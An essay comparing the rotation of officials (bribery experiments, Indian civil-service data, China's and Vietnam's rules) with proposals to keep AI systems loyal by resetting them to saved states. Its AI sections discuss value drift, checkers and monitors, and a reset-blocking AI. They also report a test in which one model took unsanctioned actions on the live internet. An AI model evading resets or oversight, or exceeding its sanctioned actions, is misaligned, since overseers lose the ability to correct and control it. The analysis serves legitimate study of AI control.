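Some bribery survived even between strangers, who had nothing to gain from returning a favour. Officials in fixed pairs made the bad decision in more than two-fifths of rounds, although everyone knew that the game would end after thirty. The bargain between firm and official should have collapsed from the start, by the reasoning that Goldberg and Milchtaich apply to governors. An official has no reason to return a favour in round thirty, so a firm should offer nothing then, and the same applies to each earlier round in turn. People evidently do not always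 reason back from a distant deadline, so a published limit on a governor's term may do less harm than the model predicts.

The experiment was small, with eighteen fixed pairs and nine groups of re-matched players, but the differences were statistically significant. The experiment probably overstates what a real rotation policy would achieve, because Abbink's players changed partners after every decision, while an official who stays for three years may deal with the same builder or landowner dozens of times.

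### Later experiments and their limits

Later studies also found that rotation reduced corrupt decisions, though it did not always discourage firms from offering bribes. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned favours less often when dealing with strangers. German players acting as firms expected this, so they offered fewer and smaller bribes.

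Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to returning the favour if they took a bribe. Under rotation just as many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer bad decisions. In Abbink's game, rotation had hardly changed the acceptance rate. Rotation therefore seems to affect different stages of the exchange depending on the rules, and a government that counted only bribes offered could miss its effect.

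These experiments isolate the effect of repeated dealings well, because the players, payoffs and penalties stay the same and only the pairing of players changes. But they leave out most of what made provincial officials powerful. Abbink's officials had no clerks, for example, whereas in a Qing county office a long-serving clerk could tell a landowner what the new magistrate would accept and vouch for both sides. The clerk could keep a corrupt arrangement going through many transfers.

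Family ties would also affect how people play the game. Two cousins can trust each other even if they meet only once on official business, because they have dealings outside the office and their relatives can punish whichever of them breaks a promise. Experiments that match strangers at random cannot test a home-area ban, because the players have no such local ties.

Abbink points out that his data do not measure the drawbacks of rotation. His officials knew no more in the thirtieth round than in the first, so no knowledge was lost when they changed partners. Measuring that loss requires records of real officials, such as those researchers have used in India.

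The experiments also assume that officials go where they are sent. In Bonn, a computer made every transfer, and players could not respond by revolting, as Shi Jingtang did when he was ordered to move in 936.

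## What modern personnel records show about outsiders and short postings

Researchers can use officials' career records to study the effects of local ties and of the knowledge lost when officials move, which Abbink's experiment left out. The richest records come from the Indian Administrative Service (IAS), which has fewer than 5,000 officers. They run most of India's districts and head its government departments. The central government assigns each recruit to one state for life, sometimes their home state, and they move between posts within it. Researchers can therefore study home service and short postings separately, which is difficult for the empires because they usually combined the two rules.

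Because IAS officers command no soldiers, their records can show how these rules affect corruption and public services, but not whether the rules prevent revolt or secession.

### Who gets to serve at home

Nearly every recruit asks to serve in their home state (87 of 89 did in 2006). But natives can fill only about a third of a state's places, and those who ranked higher in the entrance exam get priority. Home officers are therefore a more capable group from the start, so a simple comparison with outsiders would be biased in favor of the home officers.

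Xu, Bertrand and Burgess (2020), in *Organization of the State*, avoided this problem by using a detail of the assignment rule. Each place for a native belongs to a caste category, and the government ranks a recruit only against others from the same state, category and year. Suppose two recruits from Gujarat in the same caste category pass the exam in one year and there is one place for a native. The higher-ranked recruit stays in Gujarat and the other goes elsewhere. If only one passes, he has no competitor for the place. Whether a second candidate from his group passes that year is largely luck and is unrelated to his own ability.

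Recruits without a rival were 22.8 percentage points more likely to go home. They closely resembled the others in age, education and exam results, although the share of women differed. After adjusting for year, state and caste category, the effect of serving at home is roughly

(average rating of recruits without a rival − average rating of the rest) ÷ 0.228,

because only about 23 in every 100 recruits without a rival went home for that reason. The rest would have gone to the same state anyway.

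### Lower ratings in the more corrupt states

The ratings come from a survey in 2012 and 2013. Interviewers spent about 45 minutes with each of 831 people who dealt with IAS officers, including senior civil servants, state legislators, editors, company directors and heads of charities. They collected 84,379 assessments of 1,472 officers in fourteen large states. Respondents scored the officers from 1 to 5 on effectiveness, honesty, resistance to improper political pressure, concern for the poor and overall performance.

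In the simple comparison, home officers and outsiders were about equally effective. Once Xu and colleagues used the assignment rule, home officers scored 0.284 points (0.27 standard deviations) lower than outsiders, about half the gap between suspended officers and everyone else. Home officers also did worse on the other four measures.

The calculation divides by 0.228, so the underlying difference between recruits with and without a rival was probably only about 0.06 points, and even a small flaw in the comparison would matter. But the gap remained when Xu and colleagues compared only scores given by the same person, and when they allowed for whether that person knew the officer directly or by reputation.

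The gap varied widely between states. Home officers did worst in Bihar, Rajasthan and Karnataka, while in Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and Kerala they did as well as outsiders or better. The overall gap came entirely from states that ranked above average on an index of corruption. In the less corrupt states, home officers scored slightly higher than outsiders, but this advantage is uncertain. Suspensions between 1980 and 2019 followed a similar pattern, with home officers at greater risk in the more corrupt states. Differences in economic development did not explain this, but another factor associated with corruption might.

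In the corrupt states, the gap between outsiders and natives was widest among officers with more than thirty years of service, even though the outsiders had had decades to make friends in their assigned state. Perhaps nobody can form in mid-career the kind of ties that a native grows up with. Natives may also behave no worse in senior posts than they did before, but have more favors to sell because senior officers run whole departments.

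In these states, home officers also scored lower when more of the recruits who joined with them were natives. This fits Tirole's view that secret deals depend on trust, because a native surrounded by outsiders has fewer colleagues he can safely make a deal with.

### More village schools under local officers

Officers from the state where they serve look better than outsiders in *Local Embeddedness and Bureaucratic Performance* (2017), a study of about 300 Indian districts. Bhavnani and Lee measured the share of villages in each district that had a high school in 1991 and 2001. They compared it with the share of the district's IAS officers who came from that state, giving more weight to officers who stayed longer.

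Established officers can lobby for the districts they want, so natives might end up in places that were already improving. New officers have little say, and state governments often match them to districts by alphabetical order or serial number. Bhavnani and Lee therefore used the share of natives among a district's officers in their first five years of service to predict the share among all its officers.

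Raising the share of natives by 27 percentage points gave an extra 0.6 percent of villages a high school. In a district with the median 1,365 villages, that is about eight more schools in ten years, while the average district was adding about forty. Districts with more natives also had more villages with health centres, but not clearly more telephone lines, which a separate state company installed. This makes general prosperity a less likely explanation.

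The gain appeared only in districts where more than about a fifth of people could read in 1971, and in states where enough people bought newspapers. Bhavnani and Lee argue that readers who learn that an officer is neglecting his district put pressure on politicians, who can transfer him. Native officers made no measurable difference in the less literate districts. Speaking the local language did not explain the benefit.

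### Chinese leaders who rose in their provinces

Persson and Zhuravskaya (2015), in *The Limits of Career Concerns in Federalism*, studied party secretaries, the top officials of China's provinces. They counted a secretary as local if he had risen from low to high office within the province, whether or not he was born there. Local secretaries spent a larger share of the budget on education and health care, and a smaller share on construction, than secretaries who had made their careers elsewhere. Their earlier draft, *Elite Capture in the Absence of Democracy* (2010), covers 26 years and also finds that provinces under local secretaries preyed less on business.

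Persson and Zhuravskaya think the local secretaries put more money into schools and clinics partly to look after lower-ranking members of the provincial elite who had helped them rise, the kind of local loyalty the centre would have feared. Better knowledge of the province did not account for the difference. Local secretaries were also less likely to be promoted at the end of their terms, so they had less to gain from the building projects that Beijing's promotion system rewarded.

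A ban on natives would not have prevented these ties, because the secretaries formed them at work. To do that, the party would have had to move the men to other provinces much earlier in their careers.

### How the findings fit together

The two Indian studies covered officers at different levels of seniority. Bhavnani and Lee studied officers in district posts, usually in their first twelve years of service, while everyone in the survey had served for at least eight years and many were far more senior. Because the home penalty grows near the top, an officer working in their home area could do well in a district post but badly later as a head of department.

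They also measured different things. Anyone can see whether a village has a high school, but few people know who got the building contract or what he paid for it. A local officer can build more schools than an outsider would and still give the contracts to his relatives. The survey asked people in business, politics and the press about officers, but not villagers, who might have cared more about the school.

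Local ties seem to do the most harm where officials face little outside scrutiny. Literacy rates fit this pattern only loosely. In the 2001 and 2011 censuses, Bihar, where the home penalty was among the largest, had the lowest literacy of any Indian state, and Kerala, where there was no penalty, had the highest. But Uttar Pradesh had low literacy and no penalty, while Karnataka had a large penalty and literacy slightly above the national average.

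Officials also disagree about whether outsiders are more corrupt. Some whom Bhavnani and Lee interviewed in Bihar thought they were, and one complained that officers from the south stole everything and took it home to Chennai. But in an older study, outsiders described being asked to decide a case by native colleagues who owed too much to relatives on one side. A Carnegie Endowment review (2016) found that strong local ties often went with better public services. The survey of officers gives a reason to limit that conclusion to junior posts and to states with less corruption.

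### Fourteen months in a post

In the records Xu and colleagues used, the median posting lasted 14 months, and the median officer worked in 13 departments in his career. Iyer and Mani (2012), in *Traveling Agents*, followed 2,802 officers from 1980 to 2004 and found that an officer had a 53 percent chance of moving in any year. Only 56 percent of district officers spent more than a year in the job, although official guidance recommended three to five years.

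Short postings were common before independence. Two-thirds of the district officers serving in 1936 had been in their posts for less than a year. One officer, Colonel Tweedie, held ten postings between 1879 and 1885, in places as far apart as Baghdad and Jalalabad.

India's constitution prevents state politicians from dismissing or demoting Indian Administrative Service officers, and an independent commission sets their pay. But the chief minister, who heads the state government, can transfer them. A move from the finance department to youth affairs leaves an officer's rank and salary unchanged, but colleagues regard it as a demotion. Iyer and Mani argue that politicians use such moves to control officers they cannot dismiss.

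When a state got a new chief minister, an officer's chance of being transferred that year rose by about five percentage points, mostly because of moves in the first four months. Officers who had ranked in the top twenty of their intake were less affected. For district officers, the rise was 13.8 points where none of the local legislators belonged to the new chief minister's party, but only 3.7 points, which was not statistically significant, where all of them did. Chief ministers apparently had less need of a loyal officer in districts where the legislators were already their allies.

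Changes of chief minister account for only a small part of the turnover. They happened about once every three years, so five extra points each time add less than two points to the yearly average of 53. Politicians may also have had political reasons for transfers at other times. Helms, Pandya and Sekhri studied transfers after India opened more of its economy to foreign investors and found no evidence that politicians moved officers to prevent corruption.

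Frequent transfers in India make officials depend on whoever decides their next transfer, as they did in Barkey's account of the Ottomans. An officer can win good posts through skill or through loyalty to a politician. In Uttar Pradesh, parties appeal to particular castes. Officers there and in Uttarakhand, which was part of Uttar Pradesh until 2000, were nearly seven percentage points more likely to hold an important post when they shared the caste of the chief minister's supporters. Over a whole career, the officers with the best exam results held posts no more important than anyone else's. Iyer and Mani conclude that this discourages junior officers from becoming experts.

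There is also an argument for letting politicians transfer officers. Voters cannot remove an IAS officer, and in Bhavnani and Lee's explanation of the village schools, officers respond to voters only because an elected politician can order a transfer. A law that fixed every posting at three years would stop politicians from transferring honest officers in revenge, but also from moving lazy ones after complaints.

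### What turnover does to services

Iyer and Mani also checked whether districts suffered from political transfers, meaning transfers in a year when the chief minister changed. They found no significant difference in the share of children immunised by 2001 or in the completion of road projects by 2007. But in districts where the chance of a political transfer was ten percentage points higher, the poverty rate fell by 0.9 points less between 1987 and 1999. From 1993 to 1999, the effect was similar in size but not statistically significant.

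Neither result is conclusive. Chief ministers chose where to make transfers, so the districts that lost their officers may have differed in other ways, and Iyer and Mani call the poverty figures suggestive. Nearly all the districts also had fast turnover, so the comparison is between officers who moved often and officers who moved slightly more often. It does not show what an officer would achieve in four undisturbed years. The permanent local staff may also have kept vaccination and road building going while their superiors were transferred.

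The central government has tried to slow the transfers. When it consulted the states on a draft law guaranteeing district officers two years in post, eleven agreed and ten refused. In 2014 it amended the service's rules to require two years in each post and a board in every state to review transfers before the two years are up. According to CUTS's *Governance Shuffle*, many states have not set up working boards. In June 2025 Rajasthan transferred 62 IAS officers, including eleven district heads.

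### China's rules and the swap of 1973

China's rules are meant to keep officials in a post for a reasonable time and then move them on. JURIST's *China issues new regulations banning nepotism, imposing term limits* (2006) describes three regulations for officials from the county level upwards. Officials must normally complete their fixed terms, and after ten years they must transfer to another region. They can refuse a transfer only if they are ill or close to retirement. The regulations also bar leading officials from serving in the area where they were born or raised. China Daily (2006) adds that one spouse may not supervise the other.

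Under the party's appointment rules, as printed in Beijing Review (2007), people in the most important county posts "shall not normally serve" where they grew up. These posts include the party secretary and the heads of government, the courts, the police, the prosecutors and the offices for discipline and personnel. The rule is milder than the Qing rule of avoidance, which kept a magistrate out of his entire home province. Separate rules apply to counties with ethnic autonomy, where the party needs some local leaders.

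At higher levels, the party relies more on its control of appointments. Bhavnani and Lee cite a 2014 estimate that only 18 percent of provincial leaders served in their home province. Before the party congress of October 2022, Beijing appointed more outsiders as party secretaries and moved them sooner, according to Kim's *China Focuses on Replacing 'External' Local Leaders Ahead of Party Congress*. One of them was Meng Fanli, a native of Shandong in the east, who went from running a city in Inner Mongolia to running Shenzhen, on the border with Hong Kong.

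In December 1973 Mao Zedong, worried about the army, had eight of the commanders of China's eleven military regions change places in pairs. Officers had taken over much of the civil government during the Cultural Revolution, and several regional commanders also led the party in a province. Xu Shiyou had commanded the Nanjing region for about eighteen years. Two years before the swap, the defence minister, Lin Biao, had died in a plane crash while fleeing the country after an alleged plot against Mao. Mao told the party leadership that a man who stays too long in one place becomes slick. The commanders had about ten days to move and had to leave their troops and nearly all their staff behind. In their new regions they no longer ran the civil government.

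All eight commanders obeyed. The swap is one of the few modern cases that bear on revolt, because these men had soldiers, long tenure and civil power together. It separated them from all three without demoting anyone, so nobody had to choose between fighting and disgrace, as An Lushan may have thought he did. But Mao had enormous authority over the army, and a weaker leader might not have dared to give the order. None of the commanders is known to have been planning a revolt, so the swap may not have prevented one.

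### Vietnam's outsiders since 2025

Vietnam's Communist Party has gone further than China's. In late September 2025 its leader, Tô Lâm, told voters in Hanoi that serious violations by local officials were largely due to so many provincial leaders being natives, according to The Vietnamese's *Storm and Shake-Up* (2025). By mid-October no provincial party secretary ran his or her home province. On 31 October the party leadership ordered that outsiders also head provincial governments, party inspection commissions and state inspectorates by 15 December, according to VietnamPlus, part of the state news agency. In April 2026 the prime minister, Lê Minh Hưng, said that all provincial party secretaries and all heads of provincial governments and party inspection commissions were now outsiders, according to Vương's *For the first time, 100% of Provincial-level Party Secretaries*. Lao Động's *Quang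 Ninh arranges secretaries of communes, wards, and special zones* reports that at least one province, Quảng Ninh, also plans to apply the rule to party secretaries in communes and city wards.

The party's main target is what Vietnamese officials call "backyards", the relatives and businesses that gather around a local leader. Lê Thanh Hải made his whole career in Ho Chi Minh City and led its party organisation for years. His network reportedly included Trương Mỹ Lan, the property developer at the centre of the country's largest bank fraud. *How the Party is reshaping local power* (Lê, 2025) traces the ban on officials governing their home areas to King Lê Thánh Tông, who in the fifteenth century forbade officials to govern their home towns, marry local people or build houses where they served.

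Researchers have not had time to measure the effects on corruption or services. The early assessments rest on individual cases, and the most critical is Fulcrum's *The Risk of Vietnam’s Local Leadership Carousel*, which two researchers at a Singapore institute published in 2026. They accept that the old networks led to corruption, but object to the speed of the transfers. On 13 November 2025 the party moved Nguyễn Đức Trung from Nghệ An province to head Hanoi's government, and he left after fifteen days, citing his health. Hanoi's party secretary held her post for six weeks after her election. The first head of government in the enlarged province of Khánh Hòa moved to Huế after two months, so Huế's head moved to Hà Tĩnh, and Hà Tĩnh's head moved to Nghệ An.

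These leaders were also taking over unfamiliar institutions. Vietnam had merged its 63 provinces into 34 and abolished the district governments below them in mid-2025, and severe floods followed within months. The two researchers argue that newcomers who did not know the terrain, the budgets or the people were poorly placed to respond. But the chain of command was only months old, so natives would have struggled too, and it is hard to say how much worse the outsiders did. One of the two researchers had earlier found a similar drawback in the party's curbs on provincial elites, which had helped reduce abuse of power but had also slowed decisions in the provinces (Nguyen 2024).

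Outsiders can bring followers with them, as Weber's Chinese officials did. Nguyễn Tiến Dĩnh, a former deputy minister of home affairs, told Lê that an outsider who arrives with his own circle is no improvement. Five of the 34 provincial party secretaries come from Hưng Yên, Tô Lâm's home province, whereas an even spread would give each province about one. Career police or military officers hold nine of the 68 top provincial posts, and Tô Lâm came up through the police. The ban may therefore be replacing provincial networks with one centred on the capital. A ruler worried about local power bases may count that as a success, but it would not necessarily reduce corruption.

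VietnamPlus, which supports the policy, says that leaders need three to five years in a province to achieve anything lasting. The two researchers in Singapore would guarantee provincial leaders at least three years and let local party congresses choose either the secretary or the head of government. The minimum would work only if the leaders who make the transfers observed it, and India's state governments have easily ignored such minimums.

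## Proposals to reset AI systems to a saved state, and how a reset differs from rotation

Several writers have suggested keeping powerful AI systems loyal by resetting them to an earlier version. This differs from rotation because an official who is moved to another province keeps his memories, his friendships and any ambitions he has acquired.

Ordinary chatbots already work partly this way. Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and each new conversation starts from the same weights. The philosopher Bradford Saad explains in *Model weight preservation* that anything a current model picks up during a conversation sits in temporary activity or in memory outside the weights. The proposals for resets concern systems that would hold power for a long time and otherwise keep learning.

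### Shulman's short-lived copies

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman considered a hypothetical program that imitates a human brain closely enough to do that person's work. An employer could save such an emulation at its most alert, copy that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. If a task needed preparation, the employer could have one copy learn the material, then save and copy that version. Shulman thought this might raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour, since no copy would work long enough to get tired or bored.

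The same method could produce trustworthy officials. A government would choose one saved emulation, put copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations, and observe the software directly until it understood the emulation's loyalties. Every copy would begin with those loyalties. Because experience might change them, a fresh copy of the saved state would replace each one after a short period of work. Shulman imagined billions of such copies staffing an army, a police force and a bureaucracy.

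Sometimes the main purpose of a reset would be to make the system forget. Two hostile countries could let joint teams of emulations search each other's territory for banned weapons, and regularly return the teams to saved states so that they could not use what they had seen to plan an attack. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, similarly suggest that a digital inspector could search a private computer, report whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of the search.

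Resetting a mind to a saved state requires that it accept deletion. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He expects some people to see being replaced by a copy saved the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening of drinking. He cites a survey of philosophers in which more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys his body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for his country.

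### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson replied that always going back to a single saved version would greatly slow innovation. If one copy spends a year on tax cases and another on harbour works, there may be no way to merge them into one mind with both skills. A government that keeps only one version must then settle for a generalist, who does each job worse than a specialist would. Shulman's prepared versions would partly solve this problem, since a government could save a tax specialist and a harbour specialist separately. But it would have to test each one's loyalty, and the two would no longer be the same mind.

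Hanson also doubted that shared values are worth the effort. In a large mind, values may be hard to separate from everything else, so copies that adapt to local conditions may also change their aims, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. He pointed out that teams and firms share values much more than nations do. He thought contracts and property rights could get copies to cooperate with less effort. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that its life would end when it could no longer pay for computer time.

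Shulman and Hanson disagreed more about scale than about short-lived copies. Hanson accepted that workers on the same range of tasks might all be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and in his later book *The Age of Em* most emulations are temporary copies that disappear after a short task. He saw no reason for this to produce a single loyalty across a whole civilisation. Bryan Caplan, criticising that book for Econlib (2016), asked why employers would not mostly copy humble workaholics who serve without complaint. If Caplan is right, Shulman's willing minds would be easy to find. Hanson's point about lost learning would still apply, because it concerns resets at any scale.

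### Resets in an institution meant to last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, ask whether an institution run by AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Storing the goals would be fairly easy, because computers can keep many copies of a file and correct errors in them. It is harder to prevent value drift, a gradual change in an agent's goals caused by experience. Human values seem to be spread over many habits and intuitions, and if an AI's values are too, anything it learns might shift them.

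One proposal is to reduce the power of AI systems that have acted and learned for a long time and give as much control as possible to systems that have changed little. An institution would frequently reset a system whose work needs little background. A system doing long research would keep its memory, but copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new idea or design. For a new kind of problem or a very important decision, the institution would start several copies of the original system, brief each one differently and let them argue about the answer. A verdict that depended on the order in which a copy heard the arguments would be a sign of drift.

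Finnveden and colleagues do not recommend constantly resetting every system, because they accept that systems reset this way could not act competently in the world. An AI that ran a province would need to know who lived there and what it had decided last year. Resets therefore suit routine work best, and the safeguards for posts in which an official could build a local power base would mostly be tests and checkers.

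The checkers would have some of the same problems as a newly arrived magistrate. A copy fresh from storage would have information about the institution's original aims but not about later events, and it may have to get that information from the experienced system it is checking. Finnveden and colleagues concede that such a checker may misjudge individual actions, and they rely on it mainly to stop catastrophic ones. They also hope for tools that would let it read the other system's internal computations. Emperors had no equivalent way to inspect a governor's thoughts. Tests work less well on systems with long experience, because simulating years of work is expensive. A system could behave well in every short test but differently after ten years of work. Frequent resets would help by shortening the period that the tests have to cover.

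In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares reloading the original AI to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means. The ghosts would know what they had intended, but someone would first have to explain two centuries of history to them, and could influence their answer by choosing what to include. Briefing several copies of the AI differently would reduce this influence, though Finnveden and colleagues do not claim it would remove all arbitrariness.

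An institution that feared drift enough could also avoid information that caused disputes, or even halt philosophy and technological progress, which would leave its systems with less to learn. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson objects that an immortal agent need not have stable values, and that software is immortal in principle but still changes and rots. A reset can undo changes in a program, but not changes in the world it was designed for. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate internal drift in practice, but they are less sure of this than of their argument about storage.

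### What a transfer removes and what a reset removes

Rotation and resets both interrupt entrenchment, but they leave different things behind.

| | Rotation | Reset to the same saved state |
|---|---|---|
| Personal ties | Distance weakens them, but both sides remember | The system forgets; the people who dealt with it do not |
| Local knowledge | Leaves with the official, who may use some of it elsewhere | Disappears unless the saved state or the files contain it |
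| Records | Stay in the office for the newcomer to interpret | Stay only if the reset spares them, and may then carry old mistakes into the next run |
| Those who stay in place | Clerks and notables know more than the new official | Users, engineers and systems exempt from resets know more than the fresh copy |
| The successor | A different person, who may notice what the last one missed or hid | The same mind, likely to miss the same things |
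| Resistance | The official can refuse to go, and some revolted | The operator needs no cooperation, unless the system has found a way to block the reset |

Resets and rotation differ most clearly in how they affect personal ties. If a builder finds an argument that persuades an AI system to approve bad work, a reset removes any obligation the system has to him, which should break up the long-running deals that worried Tirole. But the builder still remembers the argument and can try it on a fresh copy, which will probably respond as the last one did. Under rotation, he would have to start again with a new human official.

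A fresh copy can recover much of what the reset removed if it has persistent memory, which is notes or files that an agent writes in one session and reads in later sessions. These files may hold useful local knowledge, but also promises and bad habits. Parts of an agent can also change separately, as in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), where an agent lost its assigned persona but remembered having had it. Anyone who can edit the files can influence each new copy, much as the local families who wrote Chinese gazetteers could influence what a new magistrate knew.

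An AI that returned to its saved state every day would depend on whoever could tell it what had happened the day before, even more than a Qing magistrate depended on his clerks. The people who use and maintain the system would in effect be its permanent local staff.

Resets would also change the motives for theft. A copy has no retirement to save for, unlike the governors in Tiberius's story about the flies, so it has less reason to steal unless it has aims that outlast it. It also has less to fear, because a threat of later trial, which Rome used against its governors, can't deter a copy that will be gone by then.

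### The same mind comes back

Rotation replaces one person with another, whereas a reset brings back the same mind with any fault it had when someone saved it. A simple calculation shows what follows. Let *q* be the chance that a governor is disloyal from the start in a way that nobody can detect, and let *N* be the number of governors who serve in turn. If their faults are independent, the chance that at least one of them is disloyal is

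1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

With *q* = 5 percent and twenty governors, the chance of at least one disloyal governor is 64 percent. If a single saved state with the same 5 percent chance of disloyalty serves twenty times instead, the province has a 95 percent chance of never having a disloyal governor and a 5 percent chance of having only disloyal ones. The average number of disloyal governors is one in both cases.

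If one disloyal governor could destroy the state, the saved mind is safer, because its chance of disaster is 5 percent, compared with 64 percent under rotation. If the state can survive a bad governor and replace him, rotation looks better, since his successor will probably be loyal.

The risk also changes when copies of the same mind govern every province. Avidius Cassius's revolt failed in 175 partly because the governor of neighbouring Cappadocia stayed loyal to Marcus Aurelius. If the two governors had been copies of one mind, the reasons that led one to rebel would probably have led the other to rebel too.

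Voting cannot correct a shared fault either. Finnveden and colleagues propose to deal with random drift by having many systems with slightly different backgrounds judge a question independently, then following the majority. If each system has a chance *q* of having drifted, the chance that at least two out of three have drifted is 3*q*² − 2*q*³, which is 2.8 percent when *q* is 10 percent. With nine systems and the same *q*, the chance that a majority has drifted is below 0.1 percent. But if the fault was already in the saved state, all nine systems have it and the vote will be unanimous.

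In tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), for example, one tendency recurred across separate runs. The institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models and found that one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had taken 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

One advantage of a single saved state is that a government can test it far more thoroughly than any candidate for a governorship. Once testers find a fault, they can withdraw that version everywhere. Rotation, however, can remove a fault that nobody has found, because the next person is different. A government could combine the two methods by alternating between models from different developers, although models trained on similar material may share some faults.

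### Saving skill as well as loyalty

A saved state can include skills, so a fresh copy, unlike most newly posted governors, does not have to start as a beginner. In the earlier learning-curve example, a system saved after three years of experience would begin every run at a competence of 0.95 instead of 0. Short runs would then reduce performance very little, as long as conditions stayed the same.

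Each reset discards what the system has learned since the save, such as information about a new landowner or a damaged bridge, and conditions in a province change quickly. The operator can save a newer version, but that version will include any drift up to that point. Saving after every run would preserve all the drift along with the skill, so it would be equivalent to not resetting. If the operator never updated the saved state, the copies would be further out of date each year.

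An operator must therefore decide how often to update the saved version, much as an emperor had to decide how long to leave an official in his post. The operator's decision is easier because a new version can be examined for months before it is given any power. The operator can also keep the old version in case the new one fails, whereas Xuanzong could not return An Lushan to the way he was in 742.

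The merging problem Hanson describes limits this advantage. If copies in thirty provinces each learn something different, the next saved version can start from only one of them and has to get the rest from written notes.

### Who resets the centre

Somebody has to decide when a reset happens, which saved state to use and what to tell the fresh copy. Whoever held these powers would be the central authority. Finnveden and colleagues prefer a fairly centralised arrangement for institutions with complex goals. One source would interpret the goals, and checkers would test whether other systems intended to follow that source's interpretation. Those systems could consult it about unfamiliar cases. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a single point of failure, and suggest using several interpreters that settle their disagreements before anyone acts on the result.

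Fresh copies of the original system could serve as the interpreters, so in one sense the centre could be reset too. But some process must start those copies, choose their briefings and carry out their verdicts, which requires current knowledge. An AI system that ran this process for years would be both very experienced and very powerful, the combination Finnveden and colleagues want to avoid. If people ran it, they could use it to keep power for themselves.

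Resets in the provinces would give little protection against someone who took over the centre. If a palace commander like Zhao Kuangyin, the founder of the Song, gained control of the saved states, he would have an army and bureaucracy that obeyed him and remembered nothing of the previous ruler. Shulman writes that resets could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state. Hanson worries more generally that central powers strong enough to regulate competition and change could freeze the values of their own time.

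These difficulties bear on the claim that provinces would not break away from an AI regime. Finnveden and colleagues divide internal revolts into two kinds. In the first, the army or other essential supporters change sides or stand by. In the second, rebels win even though the regime's supporters fight them. They argue that replacing essential supporters with loyal AI systems would prevent the first kind, and that overwhelming force combined with surveillance would prevent the second. They assume a centre that already has uncontested military and economic dominance and can produce any number of loyal systems. A centre that strong would face few revolts under most personnel rules, so their argument does little to show what resets would add. They are least sure about cybersecurity, since a single attack might do worldwide damage where power is highly centralised.

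Interstellar distances would bring back the old problem of slow letters in a severe form. A settlement four light-years away would wait at least eight years for an answer, so the centre could not supervise resets there. The local systems would have to reset themselves, which is like letting a governor set the date of his own recall. Finnveden and colleagues believe that distant settlements could still keep the same values and settle later differences by rules fixed before they separated. This might work if their builders had made the systems reliably loyal. Preventing a breakaway would depend mainly on that initial loyalty, because resets could correct some random drift but could not force a disloyal settlement to obey.

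### If the systems have moral status

Rotation was often hard on officials, but it did not threaten their existence. Finnveden and colleagues write that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might also matter morally. They leave the question open, but say that it may be possible to design minds that resets do not harm, and that unscrupulous rulers could use resets anyway.

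In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company often returns her to more productive states, and finds that she does office work best when she believes she has just come back from a holiday. It also regularly erases her memory, even when she behaves well, so she has no time to form subversive plans. Bradley and Saad argue that this treatment wrongs her in many ways. They think a person might survive some memory loss, but that nothing of the person remains when the company deletes a whole copy.

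Shulman's scheme relied on consent, and Bradley and Saad doubt that consent could justify Emma's treatment. The company shapes her until she agrees, so she cannot have agreed to the shaping. It also deceives her during the tests, so her consent is not informed. Shulman later became more cautious, writing with Bostrom that consent is not always enough, particularly if someone engineers it or if an unusually compliant mind copies itself into a huge exploited underclass.

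The problem matters even if we are uncertain whether such systems have moral status. Bradley and Saad argue that even a 1 percent chance that Emma's interests count as much as a human's would mean the process needs to be justified, because it involves so many copies and so much experience. If deletion is as bad as death, a government that deleted a million copies a day would, at those odds, be doing the expected equivalent of killing ten thousand people a day.

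How bad deletion is may depend on how much it removes. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, a conscious AI who dies in a parachuting accident and is restored from a five-month-old backup. She has to retake her knitting course, and it is unclear whether she must keep a promise she made after the backup. If the backup came from her childhood, the loss would be much more like death. By this reasoning, a reset after an hour takes away very little. But a system that was reset to the same state every hour for ten years would lose all ten years, and the total loss is not obviously small.

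Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving copies of early AI systems so that people can compensate them once strict safety measures are no longer necessary. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has committed to preserving model weights, partly out of concern for the models' welfare. Saad welcomes this as a precedent but doubts that it would help any particular AI to survive. He compares it to keeping a dead man's DNA and using it to create someone else. A reset also doesn't change the weights, so to preserve what it destroys, a developer would have to store each instance (each running copy) as it was just before the reset.

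AI systems' statements about resets are hard to interpret. Robert Long talked to Claude about its welfare before one release, and he told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that it tended to describe loneliness between conversations and distress at not carrying its memories forward. He does not dismiss such statements, but he thinks there are reasons to wonder whether Claude really feels this way.

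## What AI agents with and without lasting memory show about resets

Ordinary AI agents start afresh many times a day, though nobody has yet reset an AI system that governed a province. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a calendar, search engine or file editor. In 2025 and 2026, researchers compared agents that keep their memory with agents that lose it, and measured both the benefits of memory and the problems it caused.

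### What an ordinary new session clears

Whether a new session resets an agent depends on where the agent keeps what it has learned. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the model's context, internal activity, external stores and weights. The table divides external stores further because people and other agents can change some of them.

| Where the agent keeps it | What it holds | Does an ordinary new session clear it? |
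|---|---|---|
| Context, the text the model can currently see | The conversation, results from tools, opened documents | Yes |
| Internal activity | The model's intermediate calculations on that text | Yes, unless the operator saves them |
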